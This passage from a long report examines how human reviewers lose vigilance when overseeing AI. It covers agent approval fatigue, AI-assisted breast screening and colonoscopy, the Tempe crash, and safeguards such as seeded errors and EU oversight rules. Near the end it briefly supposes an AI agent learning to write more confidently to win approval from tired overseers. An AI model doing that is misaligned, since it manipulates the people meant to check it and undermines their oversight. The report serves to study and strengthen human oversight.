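| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan makes clear that these percentages come from a simulation, not from human reviewers. Turan assumes that reviewers tire as the number of reviews grows, and the conclusion follows from that assumption. The set of 125 actions is also unusual, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the actions as needing approval or blocking, whereas OpenAI's automated reviewer refused about 1% of the requests it saw.

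The conclusion also depends on the order of the requests. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, sending her the routine ones afterward could only help, because they would come too late to make her less reliable on the risky ones. But she usually cannot choose the order, because agents ask for permission as they work. The model also leaves out rest breaks, which restored performance in the earliest vigilance experiments.

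Extra review would do harm only if it made the reviewer worse at reviewing, not just because dangerous actions became rarer. Sending her all 125 actions instead of the 25 riskiest lowers the proportion that are dangerous from 40% to 12%, so even a tireless reviewer would catch a smaller share of the dangerous actions she sees. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would catch 67% instead of 86%. But about 4.9 dangerous actions would get through if she saw all 125, compared with 6.4 if she saw only the 25 riskiest.

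Anthropic's testers performed worse after many requests, as the model assumes. However, the model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, and the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If that figure is typical, preventing this decline would solve only a small part of the problem, because most failures would have some other cause, such as not understanding the commands or not caring about the outcome.

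An experiment with everyday tasks also suggests that fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people approved or refused each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

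The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unauthorised actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved most of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead.

This shows that people can approve too much without a long session. Participants may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing the rules, although Yan did not test that explanation. The result doesn't refute Turan's model, because 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone and the two systems differed in more than the number of requests.

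### Too much to check and too little to do

People in Mackworth's clock test had almost nothing to do, while someone who approves an agent's actions may have more decisions than time to make them. Errors can get through in both situations, but for different reasons.

Developers' accounts are consistent with overload. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers most often found it demanding to understand code they had not written, track changes across files and sessions, and judge whether the output was correct and complete. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

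BCG surveyed 1,488 US workers in 2026 about mental fatigue from using and overseeing AI, which its consultants called "brain fry". Such a survey can show how common the complaint is and whether people who oversee more AI report it more often, but not whether the overseeing caused the fatigue. Jobs with a lot of AI to oversee may also have tighter deadlines or more work of every kind, and tired people may describe the same amount of oversight as heavier.

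A survey like BCG's also cannot measure vigilance, because people can report only the mistakes they know about. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident about the defects they had missed. BCG also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in problems that companies might pay to solve. Its survey is still a reason to measure how well tired overseers detect errors.

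Overload is likely to grow as one person supervises several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. If four agents each send 30 requests an hour, a supervisor with no other work has an average of 30 seconds for each request.

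The same job can also involve long periods with nothing to do. In January 2026 the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. After a long wait, the agent may hand over many changes at once, so its supervisor goes from too little stimulation to too much information within a minute. An agent that talked about its progress might keep its supervisor alert during the wait, as the voice assistant did for drivers.

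## What happens in real workplaces: breast screening, colonoscopy and test driving

Most participants in the experiments so far had little to lose by missing an error. The stakes are much higher for a radiologist who might miss a cancer or a test driver who might miss a pedestrian. Hospitals also keep records of what each reader decided and whether the patient turned out to be ill, so researchers can study vigilance over hundreds of thousands of real cases.

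### Half an hour of mammograms

In English breast screening, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They find cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Readers view the images in batches of about 35 women, so they spend 20 to 30 minutes at a time looking for something rare.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch of mammograms. Normally both readers go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades for the same women. In the trial, software randomly chose whether the two readers saw each batch in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, the pair should miss fewer cancers, because one reader would be fresh for the women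 the other saw when tired.

The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The researchers had expected about one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The 95% interval for the difference goes no higher than one per 2,500, so a benefit of the expected size is unlikely. If fresh readers were catching what tired ones missed, the readers should also have disagreed with each other more often when they worked in opposite orders, but they did not.

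Individual readers did recall fewer women as a batch went on. The share they recalled fell from 6.4% for the first woman to 4.6% for the 40th, or 18 fewer recalls per 1,000 women, but their chance of detecting a cancer hardly changed.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's records to study longer sessions. They combined batches when the reader had taken no break of at least 20 minutes between them, and added cancers diagnosed within three years so they could count misses. As readers worked through 200 women's mammograms, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The number of cancers detected did not fall significantly. They concluded that experts should be free to read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row and choose their own breaks.

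The English estimate is compatible with a small decrement. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women, which compounds to a fall of about 8% over 200 women, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. An observational study of 148 Norwegian radiologists found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 women, and the English estimate implies about 4% over the same number. Both countries may have had much the same result, with a slight fall in detection and a much larger drop in false alarms.

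Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the changes to a stricter response criterion and a shorter search, with no change in d′. This agrees with recent laboratory evidence that criterion shifts account for much of the vigilance decrement. But laboratory results are a poor guide to the size of the decrement. Mackworth's observers lost about 10% of their detections in half an hour, while these readers lost perhaps 8% over a session that took most of them more than two hours.

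Several features of the job could explain this. A mammogram stays on the screen, readers set their own pace, and they must reach a decision on every woman instead of waiting for something to happen. They also read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and their centres review cancers that turn up after a clear result. The insurance reviewer's job shares the first three features, but few employers would find out which errors she had missed. The trial did not vary any of these conditions, so it can't show which matter most.

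The trial also provides a rough check on social loafing. At 16 centres, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, and at the other 30 the second reader could look it up. The detection rate was 0.88% in both groups. The centres had chosen their own systems and may have served different populations, but there is no sign that detection fell much when second readers could see the first reader's decision.

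### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

None of those readers had AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that the best evidence of AI helping doctors with visual tasks comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The main breast screening trial is MASAI, which enrolled about 106,000 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022.

In the study reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), half of the women had standard screening, with two radiologists and no AI. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all of the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored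 8 or more.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
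| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The programme with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). AI is unlikely to have increased interval cancers by more than about 18%, which was within the limit the researchers had set in advance.

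The rise in the hit rate also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would perhaps have found many of the other 65, and some might never have caused harm. The trial found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is some evidence against the second possibility.

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, so it did not measure whether AI made any radiologist more or less vigilant. But its designers did plan for the AI's influence on radiologists. Radiologists first read each examination without the AI's marks and switched them on only at the end, so the marks could not guide their first search. They could see the risk score from the start, because the designers wanted to use the prevalence effect to create a "beneficial bias". The designers expected radiologists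 to miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations, where they would expect to find cancer, and to raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones, where they would not.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The AI's apparent benefit did grow during the trial, from 20% more cancers detected among the first 80,000 women to 29% more overall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the AI more. Growing trust is the usual explanation for complacency in the laboratory, but here it may have helped, because the AI was usually worth trusting.

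### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied how radiologists respond when an AI's suggestions are sometimes wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. Beside each mammogram was a rating that supposedly came from an AI, though the researchers had chosen it. These ratings were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

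When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Experience seems to have offered some protection, although the most experienced group had only five radiologists.

This is strong evidence of automation bias. However, the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice rather than advice with no advice, so some of the gap could exist because the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were harder to rate. Neighbouring points on the scale can also lead to the same decision about recall, so a wrong rating doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. Finally, the supposed AI was wrong on nearly a third of the later images, after its users had just seen it get ten in a row right.

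In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025), Gommers and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. With AI, the radiologists were better at telling which women had cancer. They also spent longer looking at the area that contained the cancer and looked at less of the breast overall.

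Searching this way is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but it makes the radiologist less likely to look where the AI has missed a cancer. The robot's marks may have had a similar effect in the circuit-board experiment. But half of the mammograms in the eye-tracking study showed cancer, and radiologists may search differently when almost none do.

### Worse readers in a better programme

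The MASAI results and those of Dratsch and colleagues can both be right, because a programme can find more cancers even if its radiologists become worse at finding the ones the AI misses.

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have cancer. Two radiologists read every examination and find 74% of the cancers, about the same as in MASAI's standard group. Suppose instead that an AI places 720 women in the high-risk group, the same proportion as in MASAI, and that 72 of the 80 cancers are among them. Two radiologists read these examinations with the AI's help and find 85% of those 72 cancers. One radiologist reads the other 9,280 examinations, expects to find almost nothing, and finds only two of the remaining eight cancers.

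| Women | Cancers | Found by standard double reading | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 with high-risk scores | 72 | 53 | 61 |
| 9,280 with lower scores | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 80 | 59 | 63 |

The radiologists who read the lower-risk examinations do much worse than the old pair of readers, yet the programme finds four more cancers with 46% fewer readings. The gain among high-risk women outweighs the loss among lower-risk women because nearly all of the cancers are in the high-risk group. As with the circuit-board robot and its teammates, the combined result can improve while human checking gets worse.

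These numbers are invented, except for the size of the high-risk group and the 74%. The real losses may be smaller, or there may be none. MASAI's published totals can't show whether there were any, because a rise in detection among high-risk women would hide a fall among the rest. A loss might have occurred among invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists with AI found only 31 of these, against 40 with standard screening, though they found more cancers of most kinds. That difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no sign of AI giving these cancers lower scores.

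The insurance company could make the same mistake. If it judges a new checking system only by the total number of errors that reach customers, it may see that number fall and never learn that its reviewer now misses most of the errors the AI lets through. That would not matter much until the AI got worse or had to handle a new kind of claim.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who use AI may also become less vigilant in the cases they handle without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer AI systems analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like an adenoma.

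Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021. After that, the doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

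This was an observational study of a change over time, so other changes that winter could also have caused the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI are included. Doctors may have missed more simply because they were busier. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

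In the same study, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when doctors used AI, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance. But AI usually helps doctors find more adenomas, or at least no fewer, so the result would fit a change in workload or patient mix that lowered detection both with and without AI. It would also fit a broader loss of vigilance, in which doctors who relied on the system searched less carefully whether it was on or off.

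A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across.

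| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. Six doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more and two stayed about the same, although some had done fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

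The two studies can be reconciled, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, which could become a habit that persists when they examine patients without it. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are probably the easiest to miss.

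If this explanation is right, the doctors kept their skill but had become used to waiting for the box. The problem for oversight would then be vigilance more than training, and it would be most serious where AI covers some of the work and people must check the rest alone. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others not to, give both groups the same workload, and measure what each group finds when the AI is off.

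### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, and its one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

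The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the collision. For most of the last six seconds, Vasquez had been looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact.

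The Board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It described long periods of looking away as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little and lacking measures against complacency. The Board cited two further factors, which were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did little to oversee testing.

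This job was much closer to Mackworth's clock than reading mammograms is, because a safety driver may have nothing to do for miles, while a radiologist has to make a decision about every woman. Vasquez also had only a few seconds to react once the pedestrian became visible. Even though someone's life depended on her attention, she was looking at something else, much like the participants in Drody and colleagues' experiment who switched on a video during their task.

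Until the autumn before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded how the system was performing. Uber then removed the second person and made the driver responsible for the recording. After the crash, it went back to two people per car.

A colleague in the passenger seat might have saved Herzberg. The colleague could have spotted her, and Vasquez might not have used the phone with someone there to see it. But the colleague might have been looking at a laptop, or chatting. In Bergum and Lehr's experiments, a superior officer improved soldiers' detection and a peer did not. One crash can't show how often a second person prevents an accident. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many hazards drivers missed per mile with and without a colleague, and to allow for any improvement in the software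 between the two periods.

The crash provides even less evidence about machine companions. The driving software produced the work Vasquez was checking, so it wasn't a companion in any useful sense, and it gave her no sign of its uncertainty during the seconds when she could have acted. The crash can't show whether a voice assistant that talked about the road would have kept her looking at it, as one seemed to do for drivers in the Nottingham simulator.

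The Uber case does show that a camera is not enough to make someone feel watched. Uber's car had one pointing at the driver, and investigators later used the recording to work out where Vasquez had been looking. But according to the Board, Uber's supervisors rarely checked such recordings. A driver who has used a phone on earlier trips and heard nothing about it has little reason to believe that anyone is watching.

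## How to design an oversight role that keeps people attentive

A safeguard such as Uber's driver camera helps only if it addresses the reason people miss errors. Before adopting one, an employer needs to know which cause it targets, whether it has worked on real people, what it costs and how it could fail.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many of the current proposals and argues that supervising AI agents reduces the attention and skill that supervision requires. It is a position paper with no new experiments, but several of its proposals have been tested on people before. The table compares the main design choices, including some older ones.

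| Design choice | What it should prevent | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Missing errors because they are rare | A large airport study of seeds as a measure of detection |
| Making the reviewer answerable for accuracy | Too little effort | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Being swayed by that answer | Experiments on agreement with AI favour it |
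| Hiding another checker's marks | Social loafing | Experiments mostly favour it |
| Training that includes AI failures | Too much trust | One fairly small experiment favours it |
| Regular work without AI | Loss of skill | Indirect evidence from colonoscopy, which conflicts |
| Compulsory breaks | Fatigue | Little effect on detection except under a heavy load |
| Fewer approval requests | Approval fatigue | One experiment, in which decisions got worse |

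### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error planted in the work to test and maintain a reviewer's attention. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports test X-ray screeners with a practice called threat image projection. As bags pass through the machine, software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the images. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. The software records every hit and miss. Britain regulates the practice for cabin baggage, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* reports that the company has supported it there for over 20 years.

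Seeds give feedback, which helped people stay vigilant in the laboratory, and they make threats less rare, which should counter the prevalence effect. The formula for an ideal reviewer's criterion shows how strong the second effect could be. If she treats seeds like real errors, adding S seeds to E real errors has the same effect on her best criterion as multiplying the stakes of an error by

k = 1 + S/E

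Planting one test error for every real one is equivalent to doubling the stakes. At an airport, where real bombs almost never appear, planting even a few fake ones is equivalent to multiplying the stakes by an enormous factor.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested how well seeds measure detection. They compared 728 screeners' results on about 1.2 million seeded images, shown in 2.9% of bags at a European airport over four years, with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the seeds also did better in the covert tests. Those whose hit rate on seeds was one standard deviation above average had about 46% higher odds of catching the smuggled item, which corresponds to a covert hit rate of about 85%, compared with the average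 of 79%.

The airport used seeds throughout the four years, so the study cannot show whether seeding made anyone more vigilant. It does show that seeds can tell an employer who is missing threats, provided each person sees enough of them. Buser and colleagues measured this by reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

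kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

On average, 125 seeds per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, the usual minimum when a score has consequences for the person, took 214 seeds, and 0.9 took 481.

These numbers rose over the four years because the seeds became too easy. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 seeds in the first half-year and 189 in the last, as more screeners came close to finding every seed. The screeners may have improved, or they may have remembered the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more when the average hit rate approaches 90%, starting with the easy ones.

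Seeds can also be recognisable as fakes. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the images to contain artefacts and look unrealistic. A screener can learn to spot badly pasted guns without getting better at spotting real ones, and hit rates were indeed higher on seeds than in covert tests. The software's feedback can also mislead screeners, who may take a report that a suspicious bag contains no fake threat to mean that it contains no threat at all.

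Planting errors in documents should be easier in one respect, because a planted wrong date can look exactly like a real mistake. But someone has to decide which errors to plant. If the insurance company plants only wrong dates and amounts, its reviewer will learn to check dates and amounts, and her score won't measure how often she fails to notice that a summary leaves out half of the customer's story.

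### Making someone answerable for accuracy

A reviewer who expects to answer for missed errors has more reason to look for them. The potential gain is large. In Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students monitored simulated flight instruments, half of them with an automated aid that announced most events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

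In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automation failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice less often.

Making people accountable has worked less well with professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly a simulator with automated aids, imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots, possibly including some of the same people. But careful pilots may be more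 likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this pattern does not show that an employer can improve checking by making people feel accountable.

In a simulated combat task reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. They made more errors with the less reliable aid, except when they were accountable. But in an experiment with a business dashboard, telling people they were responsible did not make them verify more.

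One explanation for these mixed results is that telling reviewers they are responsible has little effect unless someone will find out what they missed. Accountability for outcomes also seems to work better than accountability for procedure. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, those held accountable for being right became more accurate than those held accountable for how they reasoned. But the insurance reviewer, unlike a forecaster, usually doesn't learn whether she was right, so her employer would need seeds or a second review to actually hold her accountable for accuracy.

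Accountability can also backfire. A reviewer who is held accountable only for missed errors can protect herself by sending back anything she doubts, so her employer should count false alarms too. She may also take the blame for an error that nobody in her position could have caught.

### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer later

If the second AI in the insurance office writes "no problems found" beside a summary, the reviewer may read the summary with that answer already in mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own decision before seeing the AI's. They cite experiments in which people agreed with an AI more often when they saw its answer before forming their own.

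The employer can also hide or delay the second AI's marks. In Cymek and Manzey's experiment on chemical products, second checkers stopped loafing when they could not see the first checker's ratings. The effect may be smaller among professionals with a strong routine, since English breast screening centres that hid the first reader's decision found no more cancers than centres that showed it. In the Swedish trial, radiologists searched each image without marks before switching them on.

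Having reviewers search before they see the AI's marks takes more time, because they have to look twice, and loses some of the AI's help. Radiologists in the eye-tracking study were better at telling which women had cancer when the AI guided their search. A reviewer may also hurry her first search because she knows a second opinion is coming. Her employer could check for this by comparing her first decisions with her final ones. If the first ones get worse over the months while the final ones stay the same, she is leaving the work to the AI.

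Judging first is harder when the AI produces the work, because the reviewer can't check a summary she hasn't seen. She could read the claim file and write down the date, the amount and the cause of the damage before opening the summary. This would keep her from looking at "21 March" in the file and remembering "12 March", but it would take almost as long as writing the summary herself. The employer could reserve it for large claims and a random sample of the rest.

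Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking short questions at important moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", and letting people choose whether to see the AI's answer. They acknowledge early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely on AI less. Reviewers may switch off such a design if they can, and they will soon settle on a standard answer if they have to answer the same question 50 times a day.

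### Training with failures and working without the AI

Training that includes AI failures is meant to counter the trust people develop while a system is right. The best evidence for it is the life-support experiment, in which students who had seen the aid fail once were less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis. Warnings seem to be much weaker than experience, since everyone who used the aid in the first part of that study had been warned and many still followed it when it was wrong.

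Such training is cheap, but it can make people reject good advice, which Dell'Acqua's recruiters already did too often. Trainers should therefore show people how often the system fails and on what kinds of case, so that a claims reviewer learns to look harder at flood damage rather than at every claim. They should also update the training when the company changes models, because the new model may make different mistakes and the old examples would direct her attention to the wrong claims.

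Regular work without AI serves a different purpose, preserving the skill that checking depends on. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task themselves, and that employers move them between assisted and unassisted versions. The two colonoscopy studies are the closest evidence, but neither tested whether planned practice prevents loss of skill. The Polish result is a reason for caution, because those doctors were already alternating between AI and unaided work when their results got worse.

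Unaided practice can also harm the people the work serves. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, so practising on patients without it could mean missing some. A hospital could use recorded examinations instead. The choice is easier for the insurance company, whose reviewer could write a few summaries a week from claim files and compare them with the AI's. That would keep her familiar with what a good summary contains, but it would not stop her from skimming the several hundred others.

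### Breaks, rotation and pace

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before they take a ten-minute break or move to another position. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, suggests that the limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, not from research on baggage screening. In one experiment in the thesis, professional screeners inspected simulated baggage for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The breaks reduced their distress but did not affect how well they detected threats.

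*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested longer screening sessions at a working airport. Over four months, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. The longer sessions did not reduce the hit rate on seeded threats when the load was low or average. When the load was high, screeners sped up and missed more threats as the session went on. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez also found that detection fell over time under high load. Among screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% at first to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled.

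Buser and colleagues think airports should consider sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. But screeners in the long-session group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The people still at the screen after 50 minutes were probably those who still felt alert. The study is therefore better evidence for letting people choose when to stop than for making everyone work for an hour.

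These results fit the breast screening records, in which performance declined little over long sessions when readers set their own pace. For people who review documents or code, limiting pace may matter more than limiting session length. A compulsory break can do harm if the queue keeps growing and the reviewer has to hurry afterwards. Rotation relieves monotony, but a reviewer who moves from one overloaded queue to another gets no rest, and after each move she needs time to remember what she was looking for.

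### Asking for approval less often

Limiting approval requests to consequential actions should save the reviewer's attention for decisions that need it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, requiring explicit verification before consequential steps, and showing people several options at that point instead of one to accept or refuse. They also suggest grouping related actions so that the reviewer sees a finished piece of work instead of 30 fragments. Grouping makes the work easier to understand, but the reviewer sees it too late to stop a file deletion or a payment.

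Fewer approval requests help only if people examine the ones that remain. People in Yan's experiment did not, and sending fewer works better in Turan's simulation only because the simulated reviewers are assumed to tire. A dangerous action could also go ahead without a request, so an employer who cuts the number of requests should have someone examine a sample of the actions that no longer need approval.

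### When watching the reviewer helps

In the vigilance experiments, people did better on some measures when a human evaluator watched them, but monitoring software in ordinary workplaces raised stress and did not improve performance on average. Part of the difference may come from what is measured and how the results are used.

Monitoring reviewers is most likely to help when it reveals missed errors and they learn about them quickly, as with Klinger's buzzers and the test items seeded into airport screening. It is more likely to add only stress when it merely records activity. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review, whether they disagree with the AI less often and, as a new idea, whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim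 as its overseer tires, in case training has taught it to win approval from tired people.

The circuit-board experiment suggests that time spent on a task is an unreliable sign of attention, since people who worked with the robot missed more defects without working noticeably faster. Time is also easy to fake once it becomes a target, because a reviewer can leave a document open without reading it. If she disagrees with the AI less often, she may have stopped thinking, or the AI may have improved. A manager could use such signs to decide when to plant more errors, but shouldn't treat them as evidence that someone is careless.

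Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could reuse the data to judge people's performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their results on seeded threats. In the last half-year of the airport study, 82% of screeners had seen too few seeded threats to measure their performance with a reliability of 0.8, which means that many penalties based on those results would have reflected bad luck. It is fairer to show reviewers each result immediately and give their managers only long-term totals. Schlund and Zitek's call-centre results suggest that people would also resent this less.

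### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

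Knowing that an aid can fail may not be enough to keep people attentive. In the NASA experiment, the students knew that their aid could fail, and on average they thought it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. If anything, they trusted it too little, but they still missed 13 times as many of the unannounced events as students without it. A company could therefore meet this part of the article with a training course and have reviewers who catch no more errors than before.

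Regulators may also find it hard to tell whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover this. If errors were deliberately seeded into the work, regulators could count how many the overseers caught, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention seeding.

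The article requires verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks is consistent with the evidence on shared checking, in which people loafed when they could see a partner's answers. But the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

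These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometrics, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

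### A reviewer of 200 changes a day

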